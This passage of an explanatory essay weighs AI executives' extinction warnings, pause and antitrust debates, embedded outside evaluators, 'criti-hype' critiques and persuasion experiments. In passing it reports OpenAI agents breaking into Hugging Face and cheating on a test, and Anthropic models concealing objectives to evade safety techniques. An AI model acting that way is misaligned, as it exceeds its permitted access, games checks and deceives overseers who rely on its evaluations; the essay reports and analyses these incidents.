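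Altman describes the danger more broadly than Amodei's scenario does. In a post quoted by Business Today, he wrote that AI could go badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. The second danger wouldn't require any misalignment, and a measure that reduces one danger could make the other worse. For example, if governments allowed only a few closely watched companies to build the strongest AI, an AI takeover might become less likely, but those companies would have even more power.

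On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if we can't understand it, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want to stop superintelligence because they expect it to be misaligned. Altman and Brockman wanted companies to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, though this would require rival companies to agree on how to measure an AI's lead over people.

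### The leaders who disagree

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). He doesn't think that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

In September 2026, Huang objected to slowing AI development. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax and dismissed a slowdown that could let China gain ground. Huang told him, "We're not going to let that happen, sir," according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Someone could say this and still privately think a takeover quite likely, if they believed China would build the same systems anyway.

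Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the same month that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, seems more worried. Commenting on the July letter, Zhao wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that can outdo even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this will bring unprecedented risks.

### Why they say they can't just stop

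In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk, yet are apparently giving in to an arms race. She finds this hard to understand because, unlike ordinary people, who can't do much about the race, these four run the companies in it. She asked why they can't talk to one another and agree to stop.

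One of the two main reasons the companies give is competition, especially from China. The Straits Times notes that Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, so American companies could fall behind if they slowed down. Altman told employees in a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

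The other reason is antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to things that harm their customers. If two car makers agreed to delay their new models, buyers would have less to choose from, and a court might treat an agreement between AI companies the same way. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a joint pause, even one meant to make AI safer. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that companies can coordinate on safety.

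This worry turned out to be realistic. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the four companies faced a lawsuit for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* quotes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, as "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, because both could keep smaller rivals out.

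But antitrust law is a reason not to make an agreement, and a company can slow down without one. The companies' only argument against doing that is that a competitor would overtake them. Slowing down alone could make things worse if the leading company would use its lead to be much more careful than the company behind it, but the world wouldn't lose much if both would take the same risks.

Some of the leaders' other activities also seem inconsistent with their support for a slowdown. TechCentral.ie notes that a couple of weeks before Coxon resigned, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang took part in a meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina, where the US government encouraged other countries to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI. Taking part doesn't prove that they agreed, but the article also cites a Reuters report that the US government's goals largely matched what the biggest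 AI companies wanted.

### The outside evaluators

Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and then governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has largely kept that promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove some details, such as customer data.

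OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves credit for acting without being forced to, but says the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. It didn't mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be backing away from it.

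In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that such arrangements can work. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks accept these supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose enormous fines. Without that threat, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn for similar work, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and they may not want to embarrass a company they hope will hire them.

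METR's right to publish is a partial answer, since Anthropic can't simply suppress a bad report. But Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objected that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This remains a problem as long as the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic has already skipped one outside check by not submitting its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. In November Amodei proposed legally requiring every leading AI company to have embedded evaluators, which suggests he also thinks voluntary access isn't enough.

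### The delays

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Business Times compares it to recent delays at OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models in September and later shelved the release of one called GPT-6.1 Astra.

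Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research is continuing during the delay, as Amodei acknowledges in his notes, which will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 more are due to follow.

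Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, nobody there may use that model to develop future ones, except for safety work. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months and immediately starts using each one for research. Even if work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle only to about four and a half months, while a 90-day wait would lengthen it to about seven. In practice the older models could keep working, so either wait would delay the next model by less. The current rule gives people two weeks to find faults in a new model, but it is unlikely to slow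 an intelligence explosion by much. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Google seems to have kept up its pace. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is not a strong source. These releases don't break any promise in Hassabis's reply to Amodei, since he endorsed a direction without saying what Google would do differently.

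Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting and said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule.

### Asking for laws

The delay was part of a longer argument for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A single p(doom) figure can obscure this dependence. Someone might put the risk at 20% if companies race and 4% if they slow down, and think each is equally likely. Their overall figure would be 12%, which doesn't show that slowing down instead of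 racing would cut the risk by four-fifths.

Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic's strategy is to lead a "race to the top", in which it adopts good safety practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but thinks that even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. He also thinks the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself. Both could be right about today's models, for which safeguards solve most problems. They disagree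 about whether the same kind of care will be enough later, which depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a law requiring leading companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new model or using it internally, and again before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Regulators could also stop a company from passing certain levels of capability until its safety measures had caught up, though Amodei doesn't propose specific levels. These rules fit the takeover scenarios much better than Musk's suggestion does, because they cover what happens before a model is released.

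Other leaders asked for government action at about the same time. Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation to protect themselves. He argued that big laboratories could easily absorb the cost, while the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The second objection doesn't apply to Amodei's plan, which would cover only the leading companies. The first is harder to dismiss, since a start-up trying to catch up with them would eventually have to pay the same costs.

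Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, raised a different problem, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy, but Le Pogam says Amodei offers nothing to ensure that the officials with power to shut it down are trustworthy too. Anyone who shares Altman's fear of concentrated power should want an answer to this before giving a regulator control over such a powerful technology.

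The international part of the plan has gone worst. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, but he also supports three bills that would tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. He supports both because he thinks a slowdown is safer if authoritarian states can't use it to catch up. Chinese leaders may therefore see little to gain from joining it.

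## Are the companies' warnings a form of marketing?

Critics make three charges against AI companies that warn of extinction: that the warnings advertise powerful products, that they help large companies get rules that hold back small rivals, and that they attract staff. Each charge has some truth, but none explains why some of the people who now run these companies feared superintelligence before they had anything to sell.

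### Does danger sell?

Critics often call this kind of advertising "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses the phrase "mind-control ray" to mock Mark Zuckerberg's repeated claim to investors that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. Someone who attacks Meta for controlling minds helps spread that claim.

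Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, and Jones now uses the word for companies that exaggerate their own faults. Michael Serazio, a communication professor, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he accepts that the risks may be real but thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

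That version is hard to refute, because even proof that the speakers were sincere wouldn't count against it. To test it, we would need to know whether the warnings increase sales, which Serazio doesn't measure. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought fear sold AI to the public, they would presumably put more of it in their adverts.

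The charge is stronger when a warning concerns a particular product. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for a general release, and gave access to a few organisations such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, Altman compared this to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI had similarly held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* notes that nothing much happened when the company eventually released it. But Mythos had found unknown flaws in several operating systems, and even Altman, a competitor, said some safety concerns would be legitimate.

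Warnings of extinction are much harder to use as marketing. A bank might pay for Mythos to protect itself from hackers, but the possibility that a later model could cause human extinction gives it no reason to buy. Such warnings also lead to calls to pause AI development, which would cost the companies revenue. Big Technology concludes that if the warnings are a marketing attempt, they are "a massive failure". Anthropic's employees also expressed their fears in internal messages, where they were not addressing customers.

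Anthropic's stock-market listing in November doesn't settle whether the warnings are marketing. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher quoted in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought the models' misbehaviour gave small investors good reason to doubt that the company could keep growing. Yet in early October, after a month of public warnings, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that these buyers lowered their estimates after a briefing on the company's finances, and again after technology shares fell.

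Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* calls the IPO the largest on record. The warnings didn't scare off enough investors to stop the sale, but we can't tell from the price whether they attracted any.

A more convincing version of the charge is that Anthropic advertises its own caution. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk has worked as "product differentiation", setting the company apart from its rivals. Anthropic more or less agrees. It wrote in its prospectus for potential investors that "the market will reward" building trustworthy and secure AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. This commercial benefit is real, but it depends on customers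 who already think AI calls for caution.

### Would stricter rules help the largest companies?

David Sacks complained that Amodei's plan amounted to regulatory capture. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to such capture because powerful companies can exploit them for economic or political gain.

Fixed costs are the simplest way to do this. Suppose a new law required every AI company to spend $50 million a year on tests and paperwork. Anthropic's revenue was roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. At that rate, the law would cost Anthropic about 0.1% of its annual revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue all of it.

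A company that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for expensive rules that applied to everyone. Amodei's plan would cover only the leading companies, and the waiting period he wants for new models would give their rivals time to catch up. The plan is therefore poor evidence that he wants to shut out rivals, even if successful start-ups would eventually face the same costs.

His position on chips gives the charge more support. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, reports that Anthropic wants tighter export controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. But someone who sincerely feared a takeover and authoritarian governments might want the same thing, so we can infer little about the motive from the policy.

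An essay quoted in *AIs and alignment with human values* says that OpenAI lobbied for less regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. This is better evidence that OpenAI's public support for regulation was partly for show than that it wanted strict rules to keep rivals out. A company that wanted such rules wouldn't normally lobby to weaken them, unless it was weakening only the parts that affected itself.

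### Do frightening stories attract staff?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, said that doomsday arguments tempt AI companies because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". He was serving on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council at the time. In the same syndicated article, carried by NDTV, he called the arguments "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking". Bristow and colleagues describe a related complaint from researchers who study AI's present harms. These researchers think that talk of extinction helps companies recruit people to build the systems causing those harms.

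If Guerrero-Saade is right, companies known for their warnings should employ unusually many people who believe those warnings. Anthropic does seem to, which is unsurprising for a company founded by researchers who left OpenAI over safety. But the warnings work as recruitment only if the recruits sincerely believe them, so the charge is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone's fear is an act.

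It gives us another reason to be careful with insiders' claims, since worry among Anthropic's staff may partly reflect who applied. Recruiting this way is also risky for the company, because people who join out of fear may later demand a pause or resign in public, as Coxon did. Guerrero-Saade gave no figures for how many people the stories attract. A company could find out by surveying new staff anonymously about why they joined.

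Individuals can also profit from speaking out. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, but says these rewards don't invalidate the warnings. Some people have risked a lot of money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) says Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon resigned about two months before a listing that was expected to make thousands of Anthropic's current and former employees millionaires on paper.

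### Does the warning to investors prove that Anthropic believes it?

In late September, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors about existential risk, and its prospectus became public on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body, or 31%. In the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, the share was about 14%.

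The State of AI points out that directors and officers have to sign such a filing, whereas Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction had few consequences for the company. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic made up the risk. But the filing is weak evidence that its executives think extinction is likely, because they had a good legal reason to mention it either way. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, but they have little to complain about if it lists one that never happens. By September, Anthropic's head of alignment science had publicly put the risk of extinction above 10%, so any sensible lawyer would have wanted the filing to mention it.

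Semafor had already asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers would word the warning. They chose "could", which commits the company to almost nothing, since even a director who put the chance at one in a million could honestly sign that sentence. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

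Some narrower admissions in the filing are more informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These claims concern existing systems, so outside evaluators can check them. A company that only wanted to look careful would have little reason to volunteer that its safety tests might be getting less reliable.

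In a promotional video for investors, Amodei said that AI could bring "an age of miracles", though he added that Anthropic must manage the risks carefully (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). If warning of extinction were good advertising, he would have had an obvious reason to emphasize it there.

### Did the industry impose the story?

The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader argument than the three charges. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says that technology companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. The companies present their founders as geniuses who build things the rest of us can't understand, and politicians and journalists aren't well equipped to challenge them. So when an AI researcher predicts extinction, people assume the researcher must know best. Ball thinks the companies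 have promoted this myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves.

Ball is right that being able to build a system doesn't make someone an authority on the end of the world. But the companies didn't invent the story. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, half a century before OpenAI was founded.

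Amodei's worries also predate his company. Alexander links to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed the danger of superintelligence. Amodei had no job in the technology industry at the time. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, an adviser he had hired suggested to its executives that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan is very similar to that proposal.

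This is strong evidence that he didn't make up his fears to sell shares. He could still have had commercial motives for his warnings in 2026, since someone can sincerely believe in a danger and still choose when and how to talk about it. Ball could also reply that the companies made an old story far more influential. But Anthropic seems to have been founded partly because people who already believed the story wanted to build AI more safely than OpenAI would.

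### How far should we trust people who profit?

Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. The company has committed about $900 billion to computing over the coming decades. In a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. Safety research may need less computing than other research, and competition may push even a frightened company to keep building. Still, these figures are a good reason to doubt that the company acts mainly out of fear.

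A warning is weaker evidence of what the speaker believes when the speaker has another motive for giving it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an executive fears extinction. If executives who fear it would warn the public 90% of the time, and those who don't would do so 10% of the time, a warning should raise your estimate to 90%. But if warnings are profitable, executives who don't fear extinction might give them 60% of the time, and a warning should then raise your estimate only to 60%. It still shouldn't lower your estimate, because a profitable warning isn't evidence that the speaker is lying.

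Whether the belief is true is a separate question. Smoke alarm sellers profit when people worry about fires, but houses do burn down, and anyone can look up how often. No such record exists for AI takeovers, so people pay a lot of attention to who is speaking. The speaker's motives matter less when others can check the claim. For example, we don't have to trust OpenAI's executives to know that its agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported the attack and METR read some of the agents' transcripts.

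Alexander also points to people outside the companies. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey were academics, and about half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. This is a good reply to the claim that the fear comes only from the companies' marketing departments. But Alexander goes too far when he calls all the corporate explanations "clearly false". He also counts Hinton among experts unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*.

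Many sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang called the companies' fears a "distraction" when he ran Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Chinese state media dismissed Anthropic's announcement as a response to Chinese competition, a view that suits a government that wants its own companies to catch up. Altman mocked Anthropic's warnings about Mythos while selling a rival product. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

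We should therefore discount LeCun's reassurances for the same reason we discount Amodei's warnings. But LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate would be just as good if he had no financial stake. People can also judge warnings separately from the motives behind them, as Jones does. He accuses the companies of criti-hype and suspects them of regulatory capture, yet calls the existential threat "very real", citing the risk of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure.

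## What do experiments show about framing and credibility?

Frightening messages about AI can make a catastrophe seem more plausible, and they don't seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does. But messages about extinction did worse than those about other topics when researchers asked Americans which would move them to act. There is also some evidence that a documented incident persuades doubters better than an authority's word. We know much less about how these warnings affect the credibility of the people who give them, because few researchers have measured it.

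### Do stories about doom distract from present harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because popular books contain wonderful stories about it, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

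Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would all read alike.

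In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, the doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as if 28 in every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the increase was 0.25 points, though the effect was less certain when people used a ten-point scale.

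Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, the doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, with 3,000 people, in which readers of the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this drop narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The correction was needed because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

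This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about biased algorithms. But critics also worry about what newspapers print and what governments fund. An editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about hiring software, and we can't detect that by surveying readers.

In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. More precisely, participants thought present harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. That is strange, since one kind threatens humanity's survival. Perhaps participants gave a high score to anything that sounded serious.

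### Why extinction came last in a test of messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

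The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times, so the researchers could work out how often it beat the others.

The advantage of forcing a choice is that people can't give everything top marks. The disadvantage is that the scores are only relative. Suppose two people have these chances of signing a petition after reading each message:

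| Message about | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 90% | 9% |
| Children | 85% | 6% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 80% | 3% |
| Extinction | 75% | 1% |

Both would pick jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Yet Anna would probably sign a petition about extinction, while Ben almost certainly wouldn't sign a petition about any of these topics.

The ranking also doesn't measure whether people believe the message. Someone might think AI could kill everyone but see no point in writing to a local politician about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but also research suggesting that the public thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

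Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental-health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Better wording might have helped the existential-risk theme too, but that theme came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

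Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for messages about AI. The explanation about avoiding death seems the weakest, because people in their focus groups repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and messages about children did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk. The third explanation fits both results better, since parents can easily imagine losing a child and nuclear weapons are familiar.

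The authors take existential risk seriously, but they want campaigners to mobilise the public around everyday harms and then use that support to win rules that also reduce existential risk. Their test supports the first step. They admit the second may fail, because politicians could respond with a narrow rule, such as an age limit for chatbots.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that happened to fall before and after the full story came out. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

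In late July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that people should worry about a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

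This is the most direct evidence we have on whether the incidents of 2026 made takeover scenarios more believable, but it is weak. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have improved the results, and so could differences between the July and August participants.

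Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make a takeover seem like something for superheroes to deal with. Engagious's participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Engagious thinks that such films gave them a familiar reference point. To find out who is right, someone would have to test the same script with and without the comparison to science fiction.

Engagious's result is consistent with the low rank of existential risk in the earlier test. Its script began with jobs, harm to children and other present problems before moving on to Hugging Face and future catastrophes. The earlier test compared short messages about extinction directly with messages about jobs and children. People may well accept a warning about catastrophe as the last step of a longer argument and still find it the least compelling of four short messages.

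Campaigners might not need people to believe in a future AI catastrophe to win support for their policies. In the July groups, participants supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for AI and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about such a catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea than of these specific rules.

### Showing the evidence instead of citing experts

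A better-controlled experiment compares authority with evidence, but it concerns climate change. In *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, Kim (2025) randomly assigned 1,435 people to read different articles. One version of the main article predicted severe flooding in Miami Beach and supported this by quoting scientists and respected institutions. Another made the same prediction but explained how scientists measure the sea level and use the data in forecasts. A control group read about the Nobel Prize.

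People who read either article about flooding accepted its claims more than the control group did, by an average of 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. Acceptance was 0.20 points higher with the explanation than with the quotations. This gap was 0.31 points among people with low trust in scientists and not significant among those with high trust. The result resembles that for Engagious's conservatives, who were unmoved by the executives but responded to an incident.

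The explanation worked partly because people felt less pressured by it. But it didn't make the article significantly more credible, and neither version increased support for climate policies. The dissertation also discusses a 2024 study by Kim and Liu, in which people with no trust in climate scientists responded better to a message about scientific consensus. Evidence may therefore not always work better than authority on people who distrust experts.

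It is also easier to show people evidence of rising seas than of an AI takeover. Climate scientists can measure sea level with tide gauges and satellites, but there is no superintelligence to study. Advocates can point out that OpenAI's agents cheated on a test in July, but the audience would still have to accept a long argument connecting that behavior to an AI takeover.

### How far can an argument move people?

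The largest change was among people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by about 50 minutes of discussion and questions. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections on stage, surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

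The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis used the middle of each range, so the median jumped by 20 points when it moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

The survey had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. People who have just spent an hour listening to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the survey report. It discusses these problems, but it would have been better if someone else had done the study.

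People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The difference could be chance, but a talk that impresses newcomers might have little effect on people who already know the arguments.

In 2024 AI Impacts found much smaller effects when it showed written arguments to members of the American public. In its main poll, about 500 people estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was only about 1.3 percentage points.

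One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People can therefore find a message compelling without changing their minds about the danger, which is a reason for caution about the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who also asked people what they found compelling.

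The argument that experts are worried was the least effective at raising estimates. The text implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%, so someone who trusted the experts had good reason to become less worried. This is a simpler explanation than that people don't care what experts think. An advocate who quotes a percentage to alarm people can therefore reassure those who had feared something worse.

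Counterarguments mattered too. When AI Impacts printed objections under each argument in a small early round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Soares also faced objections at Harvard, but he could answer them in person.

Length may explain some of the other differences between studies. In a 2021 American experiment, Brewer, Wilson and their co-authors gave people a single sentence about AI. Among those told that AI could spell the end of humanity, 55% supported developing it, compared with 59% of those told that it could improve lives and 58% of those told neither. In May 2024, other researchers gave some of their 3,165 American participants a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. They reported that the articles strongly influenced what people believed about AI and whether they supported it. But the articles covered everyday matters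 such as jobs, health care and education, so the results don't show whether a long story about a takeover would have as strong an effect.

### What happens to the speaker's credibility?

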